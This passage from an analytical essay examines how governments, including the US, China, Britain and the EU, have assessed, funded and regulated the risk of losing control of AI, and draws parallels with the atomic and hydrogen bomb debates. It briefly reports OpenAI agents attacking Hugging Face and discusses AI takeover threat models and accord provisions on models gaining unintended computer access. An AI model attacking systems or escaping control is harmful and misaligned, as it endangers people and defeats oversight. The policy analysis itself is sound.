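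On Monday 14 September, China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei. News reports differ on what it rejected. In one of Mint's two accounts, from the Wall Street Journal, a ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and as part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. In Mint's other account, a journalist asked the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, and he answered that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make international cooperation on regulating AI more difficult. If that account is right, his answer defended China and did not address whether AI might kill everyone.

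Amodei's proposal was also unequal. He wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as CBS News quotes him, so that they would have room to slow down. He supported continued restrictions on chip exports for the same purpose. China would stay behind while the Americans decided how fast to go. Even a Chinese government convinced of the extinction risk could refuse such terms, so China's refusal is poor evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

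There are some signs that China would not welcome an equal slowdown either. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or grand international agreement "might not be the right frame" for engaging Chinese companies and officials. She suggested smaller projects, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity and keeping AI away from terrorists. A government that feared the danger and objected only to the terms might also have proposed an equal slowdown, but news reports of the ministry's reply mention no such offer.

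### Catching up, influence or a distant danger

The simplest explanation is that Chinese leaders sincerely worry about losing control of AI but worry more about remaining behind the United States. This is the third position, and it fits what Xi has told his own officials since 2018. A government in second place could also hold the fourth position, that its own restraint would change nothing. If the first uncontrollable system is likely to be American, a Chinese pause would do little to prevent it. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who said in July that the United States retained a clear lead in advanced chips and the most expensive kinds of model development, with China its closest competitor. On this explanation, China should become more willing to slow down if the United States slowed first or if China caught up.

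Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China puts more emphasis on influence. The day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization based there. Schaefer calls it China's bid to compete with the United States over the global rules for AI, and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Xi offered those countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. A government that wants to host the world's discussion of AI safety has to appear concerned about it. Xi himself connected safety with influence on 8 July, when he told the scientists, under the same heading as ethics and security, that China should increase its influence over international rules.

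But officials could talk about the danger to gain influence whether or not they believe in it, and some evidence suggests the warnings are not only for foreigners. Xi raised his alarm about future technologies with the party leadership at a Politburo session in January, though the party did publish a summary. The foreign ministry writes for foreigners, yet its account of the July speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept the phrase about human control and left out the one about loss of control. The omission may mean nothing, since the ministry shortened much of the speech, but it would be a strange cut if Xi had included the phrase mainly to impress people abroad.

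It is also possible that Chinese officials accept the danger in principle but think it is far away. In the Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried, some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories said the technology is so immature that an existential threat looks distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab pointed out that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are further ahead. In July Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, the kind of work that had led Coxon to resign from Anthropic. Tang also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI makes decisions, so he evidently thought the danger was real.

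Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a history that supports this explanation. She writes in DigiChina's collection that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority and thought it enough to regulate the applications built on them. Leaders usually mentioned safety last or only briefly. Safety became a higher priority as Chinese models neared the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and she notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

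Lu's history best explains why the warnings became more frequent in 2026, and the wish to catch up best explains why they have not slowed development. If both explanations are right, Chinese concern will probably grow as Chinese models improve, and will be greatest when the least time is left to act on it. Stricter rules for the most capable Chinese models would be better evidence of concern than another speech. Schaefer expects more testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. Even those measures would be ambiguous evidence. Arcesati notes that reported plans to restrict foreign access to Chinese open models could come from worry about alignment or from a wish to keep valuable technology at home.

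Chinese and American leaders also make their statements differently. When reporters ask Trump about extinction as he leaves an event, he answers on the spot. Xi mostly speaks from prepared texts and seldom takes questions, so nobody has had much chance to get a denial from him. Chinese officials who disagree with him don't usually tell foreign newspapers. Some Chinese scientists are openly alarmed. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that "the hidden danger of human extinction" was growing by the day. But he was writing as a researcher, and his warning doesn't show what the Politburo thinks.

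### Britain and the European Union

Britain was the first large country to make the danger a central theme of its diplomacy. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech in London that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people should not lose sleep over it and that his government would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said that some of this harm might be unintentional and arise from problems of control and alignment. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration did not promise to slow AI development, which is probably one reason so many governments could agree to it.

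British leaders spoke less about catastrophe after the Labour Party took office in 2024. The new government's AI plan of January 2025 was mainly about growth, and the next month Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration. British officials complained that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough about national security, so refusing to sign did not mean they denied the danger. In September 2026 King Charles III invited industry leaders to a meeting in Scotland to consider "whether a shared set of principles can be developed" for AI, according to CBS News. The king does not make government policy, though, and his invitation did not commit ministers to anything.

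The European Union has been more consistent in asking for rules. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the European Parliament a statement in which researchers and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Constantin reports that in September 2026, the week Coxon resigned, the EU called for global rules ahead of the meeting between Trump and Xi.

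Europeans have their own reasons to want global rules. The EU already regulates advanced AI models by law, so global rules would impose on American and Chinese competitors something like what companies selling in Europe already face. The Commission also still seems to want to compete. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen said that AI had to be safe, but also that the AI race was far from over and global leadership was still up for grabs. She made the same case for going faster as Washington and Beijing, but supported binding rules more than they did.

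### Russia, India and the countries that met in Shanghai

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but also that the technology brought threats that were hard to predict. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he compared AI and genetics with nuclear weapons, saying that the nuclear powers had begun to negotiate once they felt that their existence was at stake. He said that AI research could not be stopped, just as the use of gunpowder could not be, but that the time for an international agreement would come when countries recognised the threat.

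Putin's argument comes close to the fourth position for now, with a bargain later. It depends on countries recognising the threat in time, and he named no event or measurement they could use to judge when to act. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Russia was among the 29 countries that agreed to found China's new organisation in July 2026. That shows an interest in a forum that Americans do not lead, but it does not show how Russia views the danger.

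India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was more reassuring when he co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. He said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to their common future. He did not explain why people would keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves, which is the point in dispute. India had nonetheless signed the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to catastrophic harm, just over a year earlier.

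The leaders who spoke after Xi in Shanghai, including the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, seem to have had different worries. According to the foreign ministry, they and other participating leaders said that AI carried potential risks but might also be humanity's greatest opportunity for development. They wanted all countries to share the technology and govern it together. The ministry had reason to emphasise whatever suited its new organisation, so its account may leave out more anxious remarks. Even so, a government whose people have little access to advanced AI has obvious reason to worry first about being left out.

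### Whether governments that are behind speak more freely

A government with little chance of winning the AI race gives up little by asking everyone to slow down and might gain a great deal, so governments further behind would naturally speak more readily about the danger. This pattern seemed to hold in September 2026. The American president, whose country was ahead, called the warnings a conspiracy. The Chinese government, in second place, acknowledged the danger but defended its pace. The EU, well behind both, asked for global rules.

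The pattern is much weaker over a longer period. The United States was already ahead in the autumn of 2023, when the Biden administration treated the danger as real, and it was still ahead when Trump denied the danger after the change of government. Britain's tone also changed between 2023 and 2025, though its prospects of leading the world in AI did not change much.

China is a more awkward case because, according to DigiChina contributor Lu, its government took the danger more seriously as it got closer to winning. Her account may overstate the change, since in 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration and published an initiative that, according to Xinhua, called for AI to be safer and more controllable. But those commitments were brief and general. The regulator's description of AI competing with humanity and Xi's remark about loss of control came later, when Chinese models were stronger.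 A country near the front may take the danger more seriously because it has more direct experience of what the systems can do.

Russia and India do not fit well either. Both are far behind, and neither leader used the occasions described above to ask for a slowdown. Putin thought research could not be stopped, and Modi played down the fear of superior machines. Being behind makes it easier for a government to warn about AI, but it may still prefer to ask for access to the technology.

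Nobody could confidently measure how a government's rank affects what it says, because there are so few governments to compare and elections and summits also influence their statements. The result would also depend on what counts as speaking about the danger. Naming it requires almost nothing of a government, and American, Chinese, British and European leaders have all done so since 2023. Support for binding limits on the pace of development is much rarer among people in office. In 2025 more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for the United Nations to set binding limits on AI, according to Lu. The former heads of state could sign without having to slow down a national AI programme.

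## What governments have spent, assessed and agreed

Governments have spoken about the existential risk from AI, assessed it, spent money on reducing it and signed agreements that touch on it. The United States has studied the risk and spent small sums on reducing it, but mostly leaves AI companies to regulate themselves. The European Union has binding rules.

### The American assessment of 2024

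In December 2022 Congress ordered the federal government to assess threats to human civilisation, including AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which had support from both parties, defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", according to Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*. That definition would exclude a future in which people survived under the permanent control of machines, but the act also covered global catastrophes, and such a future would presumably count as one.

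The original bill would have set up a committee of several agencies, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*. In the final law, Congress gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which organises disaster relief. Neither has much say over how fast AI develops. Their first report was due within a year and further ones every ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823*. The assessment came out in 2024, so the next may not appear until the 2030s, after the date by which Coxon said AI could kill everyone.

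The department commissioned the work from RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They could give odds for the natural hazards, such as an asteroid or comet about three kilometres across hitting the Earth (roughly once in 10 million years) or a supervolcano erupting (about once in 15,000 years). They gave no figure of their own for AI, because they judged the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and dependent on what people decide to do. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

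The researchers mostly treated AI as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by helping someone cause a pandemic. They were more sceptical about loss of control. They wrote that nobody could know the chance of an AI takeover over a century, but that there was "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years. They described theories of how it might happen as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

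A lack of compelling evidence for the risk does not show that it is negligible. On the same page, Willis and colleagues reported surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave a 2% to 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, over a longer or unspecified period. For the 30-year judgement they cited two works, an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the sudden appearance of new abilities in language models is a mirage. Neither is about whether people could keep control of a much more capable system. The judgement is also two years old. It has become harder to call the subject purely philosophical since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though they came nowhere near taking over the world.

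Given that scepticism, it is surprising that the researchers listed pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as one of two ways to make a catastrophe less likely, though they did not recommend it. They recommended that governments make plans once an assessment has "adequate evidence" behind it, a standard they said AI did not yet meet. They also advised planners to adapt to uncertainty that research cannot remove. That advice is more useful here, because the most convincing proof that people cannot control a system would be that they had lost control of it, and by then a plan might be useless.

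Besides a study, Congress wanted federal emergency plans to include a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. This was the part of the law most likely to change what officials do, but it had the least to offer on AI. Willis and colleagues considered planning for recovery inapplicable to AI because nobody could say what form the disaster would take.

The assessment is good evidence that someone in the American government had asked about the danger by 2024, but it does little to show that the answer influenced anyone. RAND researchers wrote the assessment and noted that its results did not necessarily reflect the department's opinion. Neither Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 nor Hegseth's military strategy of January 2026 mentions the assessment, and it is hard to name an American decision about AI that was based on it.

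Britain regularly updates a national risk register, which emergency planners use to decide what to prepare for. The public edition of August 2023 classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem, and did not include it among the emergencies it rated for likelihood and impact. Its examples of harm were disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. Two months later the prime minister warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely. Britain also keeps a classified assessment, so ministers may have seen a fuller treatment of the risk.

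### Public money

The clearest public spending on the risk goes to government institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. That year the government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, about eleven times the institute's annual budget.

The gap between the American figures is wider. Congress allowed up to $10 million in its 2024 budget for an AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, 1,340 times that amount. The British institute's budget was more than eight times that of the American one, although Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's.

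These comparisons are crude. The Pentagon's request covers drones and vehicles as well as software, and scientists can use a supercomputer to study safety. Testing a model also costs much less than building one, so a government that cared equally about both would still spend more on building. Intelligence agencies may do relevant work in secret. Some of the institutes' work, such as research on cyberattacks and, in the American case, on the weaknesses of Chinese models, has little to do with extinction. Actual spending on preventing loss of control might be lower or higher than the institutes' budgets, depending on what the secret work is.

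The gap is still informative, because the usual reasons for racing do not explain it. Officials who fear a Chinese victory, or who think an American pause would be futile, have a reason not to slow down, but that is no reason to avoid funding research on how to control AI. Such research would hardly help China win and might make American systems more useful. A government that took the danger seriously but felt unable to slow down should, if anything, be especially keen to fund it. If it spends very little, the more likely explanations are that it has not thought about the danger, thinks the danger negligible, expects companies to pay, or doubts that the money would achieve anything.

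*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers another explanation, which does not require anyone to be ignorant. In its economic model, the less likely a society is to survive, the less it values the future and the less it invests in it, including in its own survival. The logic is sound, but the effect is probably small at the risks people usually discuss. Even a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, the level Hubinger's estimate exceeds, is about 1% a year, which would add about one percentage point to the annual rate at which a government discounts future benefits. American agencies already use rates of up to 7%, and spending to prevent catastrophe can look worthwhile at that rate too.

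### Weighing the risk by the government's own rules

American agencies have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and agencies use it to judge rules in areas such as road safety and pollution.

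The United States has about 340 million people. Suppose a policy would cut the chance that all of them die by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. It would save 340,000 lives on average, and its value would be

340,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.4 trillion.

That is about a ninth of annual US GDP. The calculation excludes foreigners and future generations and does not depend on unusual moral views.

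In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley made a more cautious version of this calculation for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would then save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assumed that the government would pay everything at the start and get the whole benefit ten years later, and discounted the benefit by 7% a year, which reduced it to $646 billion. All the measures they proposed would cost less than $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life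 saved would belong to Americans already alive.

They considered those assumptions too pessimistic. With a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were more than twenty times the cost. They also pointed out that, on the cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion programme would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost, because all of them would be safer.

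Shulman and Thornley allowed up to $10 billion over the decade for research and governance work on AI, a very small part of the total cost. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring took most of the rest. On their most cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Spread evenly, that sum would be $1 billion a year, and the $10 million that Congress allowed the American institute for 2024 was about 1% of that. Shulman and Thornley welcomed a separate $20 million in research grants from the National Science Foundation, which would cover about a week at the same rate.

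The probability of catastrophe is the most obvious figure to dispute. Shulman and Thornley started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that such AI ends in disaster. Willis and colleagues would call both numbers deeply uncertain. A sceptic who puts the whole risk for the decade below 1 in 1,000 cannot accept that any programme would cut it by 1 in 1,000, but would have to be extremely confident to reject a programme that needs to cut it by only 1 in 65,000.

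The objection that nobody knows what the money would buy is harder to answer. Shulman and Thornley admitted that they lacked the space to defend the 0.1-point reduction fully. They asked readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and suggested that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This expresses their judgement but gives no evidence for it. The estimate also covers the whole set of measures, so the total could look good even if the AI spending were worthless. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, wrote that it remained uncertain how well legal and policy measures work against such harms, and they consulted 24 experts to find the most promising. A government could accept the arithmetic and still not know what to fund, but that would be a reason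 to start with small programmes and find out which ones work, rather than to spend almost nothing.

Critics also complain that such calculations count the losses from a catastrophe but leave out the benefits of taking the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls this complaint partly fair. The complaint is fair against a pause in AI development, because a pause could delay new medicines and economic growth, but it has little force against research that lets development continue.

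The distinction between research and restraint matters even more once China is included. Under the rule from the first section, restraint is worthwhile if *d* × *C* > *r* × *L*, where *d* is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, *C* is the loss from a catastrophe, *r* is how much it raises the rival's chance of winning, and *L* is the loss if the rival wins. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points and raise China's chance of winning by 30 points. Then *d* × *C* is $3.4 trillion, and the slowdown is worthwhile only if losing to China would cost less than about $11 trillion, roughly a third of a year's output. Many officials would put the cost of defeat much higher. If the slowdown cut the risk by 5 points, it would be worthwhile unless defeat cost more than $567 trillion. Whether Trump or his critics are right under the government's own rules therefore depends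 on how much a slowdown would achieve. The case for safety research under those rules is much clearer, because research barely raises the rival's chance of winning.

Some people think extinction does not belong in a calculation like this at all. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats total ruin as an infinite harm because it is permanent, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every possible gain. Permanence does matter, and ordinary methods probably undervalue it. But the rule gives no useful advice when every option carries some chance of ruin. An official who believed that a Chinese victory carried even a tiny chance of extinction, perhaps through careless development, would face an infinite harm either way and have no basis for choosing.

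### Binding rules in Europe and a voluntary accord in America

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models must assess four risks, including loss of control.

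This is the fifth position, accepting the risk and changing conduct, at least on paper. European officials would have had little reason to write loss of control into the code if they thought it was a fantasy. But Europe gives up less than it seems to, because most of the companies affected are American and the union has few leading developers to hold back. How the Commission uses its powers will be better evidence than the powers themselves. If it withdrew a popular model because of a risk of losing control, despite complaints from European businesses and Washington, it would be hard to doubt that it was weighing the danger.

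The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. In early summer 2026, Trump signed an order under which AI companies could volunteer their new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz called the order full of loopholes, including an exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, while the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they act as intended, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check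 that these controls work, and both are to report their findings to an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord gives more attention to loss of control than Trump's public remarks did that month. He had called the warnings a hoax, and then signed a document asking companies to watch for models that gain access to computers in ways nobody intended. But the accord does not name a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or method of testing. Each company can choose its own, at least until the signatories agree on the standards they have promised to develop, and each pays for its own auditing and testing. A government that had never considered extinction could sign such a document just to calm the public after a summer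 of alarming news.

Trump's other actions that week fit this less flattering explanation. On the day of the accord he ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The new term was meant to capture the technology's promise. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. It must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027. That report could provide better evidence than the accord, particularly if it estimates the risk of losing control of AI or explains why it does not.

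On 3 December, after the signing, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim for their board committees to review compliance by the end of January. Outsiders can check whether the companies keep these commitments, but the commitments concern only whether procedures exist. A company could meet every deadline while training a model that its own auditor considers dangerous.

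### The dialogue with China

The other new arrangement of September 2026 came out of Xi's visit to Washington. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China welcomed the talks, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

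In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments expected to share good practice in testing models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the work had begun with the establishment of the dialogue. He said the two sides were still setting up the incident channel, and he did not announce any results.

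Talks are a necessary first step towards limits that would bind both countries, so the dialogue could test the claim that American restraint would be futile. But neither government has announced that it will discuss limits on how fast either side develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now. He thought China was close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

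The incident channel is easier to agree on because it is useful even to officials who think the idea of extinction is absurd. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, word should quickly reach both leaders. A channel could save a great many lives in such a case, but it would help much less with a system that nobody can stop, because the other government might learn of the disaster and still be unable to help.

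The channel also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, who advises businesses on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. The American task force was still discussing reporting standards in November. Until Washington requires such reports, it can warn Beijing only about incidents it discovers or companies choose to disclose.

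## How governments weighed extreme dangers in earlier weapons races

Papers from earlier weapons races show how people inside governments handled four dangers that could have reached far beyond the enemy.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and would be hotter than anything people had made before. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion also releases energy, so each reaction could set off others until the whole atmosphere burned. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* quotes Hans Bethe, who was also there, as saying that the idea "caused great excitement".

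Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the meeting to that summer. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it in July 1943, but Bethe's memory supports the earlier date.

Fire could spread through the air only if fusion added energy faster than the hot air lost it. Electrons in hot air lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Bethe soon calculated that nitrogen nuclei were extremely unlikely to fuse, and Teller accepted his answer. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument at length in a secret report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that practically every sufficiently energetic collision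 caused a reaction, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that seemed possible.

Even on those assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, above 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats the air to only a few million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also concludes that a nuclear bomb cannot create the conditions for such a fire. Teller and his colleagues still wrote that more work was "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and few experiments supported it. By then the United States had tested atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan.

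Physicists disagree about how certain anyone could have been, before the Trinity test in July 1945, that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe said he had been completely certain, and in an essay reissued in 2020 he compared the bomb with stars, where the reaction between protons and carbon is so slow that the sun's carbon would last several million years. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that the scientists could not strictly rule out ignition without measurements. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee took those measurements in the early 1950s with a purpose-built accelerator, and found fusion less likely than Teller had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data.

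The best-known estimate of the risk is also the least reliable. In a 1959 account of an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, because ignition was impossible and there was no probability to compare with a limit. According to Nautilus, it is doubtful how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

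The three-in-a-million figure also fits poorly with Compton's other remark that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, that remark rules out any risk. If Compton did set such a limit, he set it for the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is small, but it amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average.

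There is no known record that anyone asked President Franklin Roosevelt or his successor, Harry Truman, to decide whether the risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable. The lack of a record is weaker evidence that Roosevelt was never asked, because he kept no diary and wrote little down. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project for the army, later complained that the physicist Enrico Fermi had been taking bets on whether the atmosphere would burn, so Groves knew of the fear by the time of the test. Bethe said Fermi was joking to relieve the tension. Adolf Hitler is the only head of government known to have heard a version of the question. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote after the war that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a fission reaction could be kept under control. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted", but joked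 that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Nautilus says Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time, not because of this danger.

The Americans kept working while they checked the danger because they feared a German bomb. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could have caused the same disaster, so American restraint alone would not have made the world safe. That argument no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, but the project did not slow down.

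The scientists' answer was correct, and Ord praises them for looking into the danger, but he thinks they worked in poor conditions. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had reason to want a reassuring answer because the bomb would help their country. He suggests the government could have asked one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently.

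Ord's best evidence is a later mistake about Castle Bravo, a 1954 test that American scientists expected to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. An error of that size would not have made Trinity dangerous, since the air was tens of thousands of times too cool. But the Bravo scientists had overlooked a reaction, and a safety margin protects less against something nobody thought to include.

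### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and American officials had to decide whether to respond by building a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". It uses a fission explosion to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme. Eight of the nine members of the advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

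None of the eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse the hydrogen bomb programme, although they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once fusion had been ignited, engineers could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The only limit was what an aircraft could carry, and a bomb delivered by ship would not have that limit. The committee was not pacifist, since in the same report it urged more production of nuclear material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

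Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the country to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They wrote that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", which is close to the rule that restraint is worthwhile if *d* × *C* > *r* × *L*. They also argued that restraint would help the rival only slightly, meaning that *r* was small. They wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

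Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members, wrote separately that the weapon's very existence would be "a danger to humanity as a whole" and called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their proposal was nonetheless the more conditional one. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect another power's test even without inspectors, and could rely on its atomic bombs if someone broke the pledge. Their proposal answered the objection that one side's restraint is futile, because the pledge would give each side a reason to hold back as long as the other did.

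Not all of the committee's fears were well founded. The majority was alarmed that radioactivity from only a few large bombs might have worldwide effects. Countries have since exploded many such weapons in the atmosphere, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb in 1961, and the fallout harmed people but did not threaten the species. The committee's warning that the weapon's explosive power had no natural upper limit was better founded.

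This time the question reached the president. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners described a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more, and said they could not settle the matter themselves. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) also took up the question, publishing a staff study of the hydrogen bomb and international control. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted the weapon, had ordered the study the previous autumn.

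Truman asked three officials to advise him on the hydrogen bomb: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission and had doubts about the bomb. They met him on 31 January 1950. According to R. Gordon Arneson, an aide to Acheson, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They said yes, and he replied that in that case the country had no choice. A few days later, he told an aide that nobody wanted to use the bomb, but the United States needed it to bargain with the Russians.

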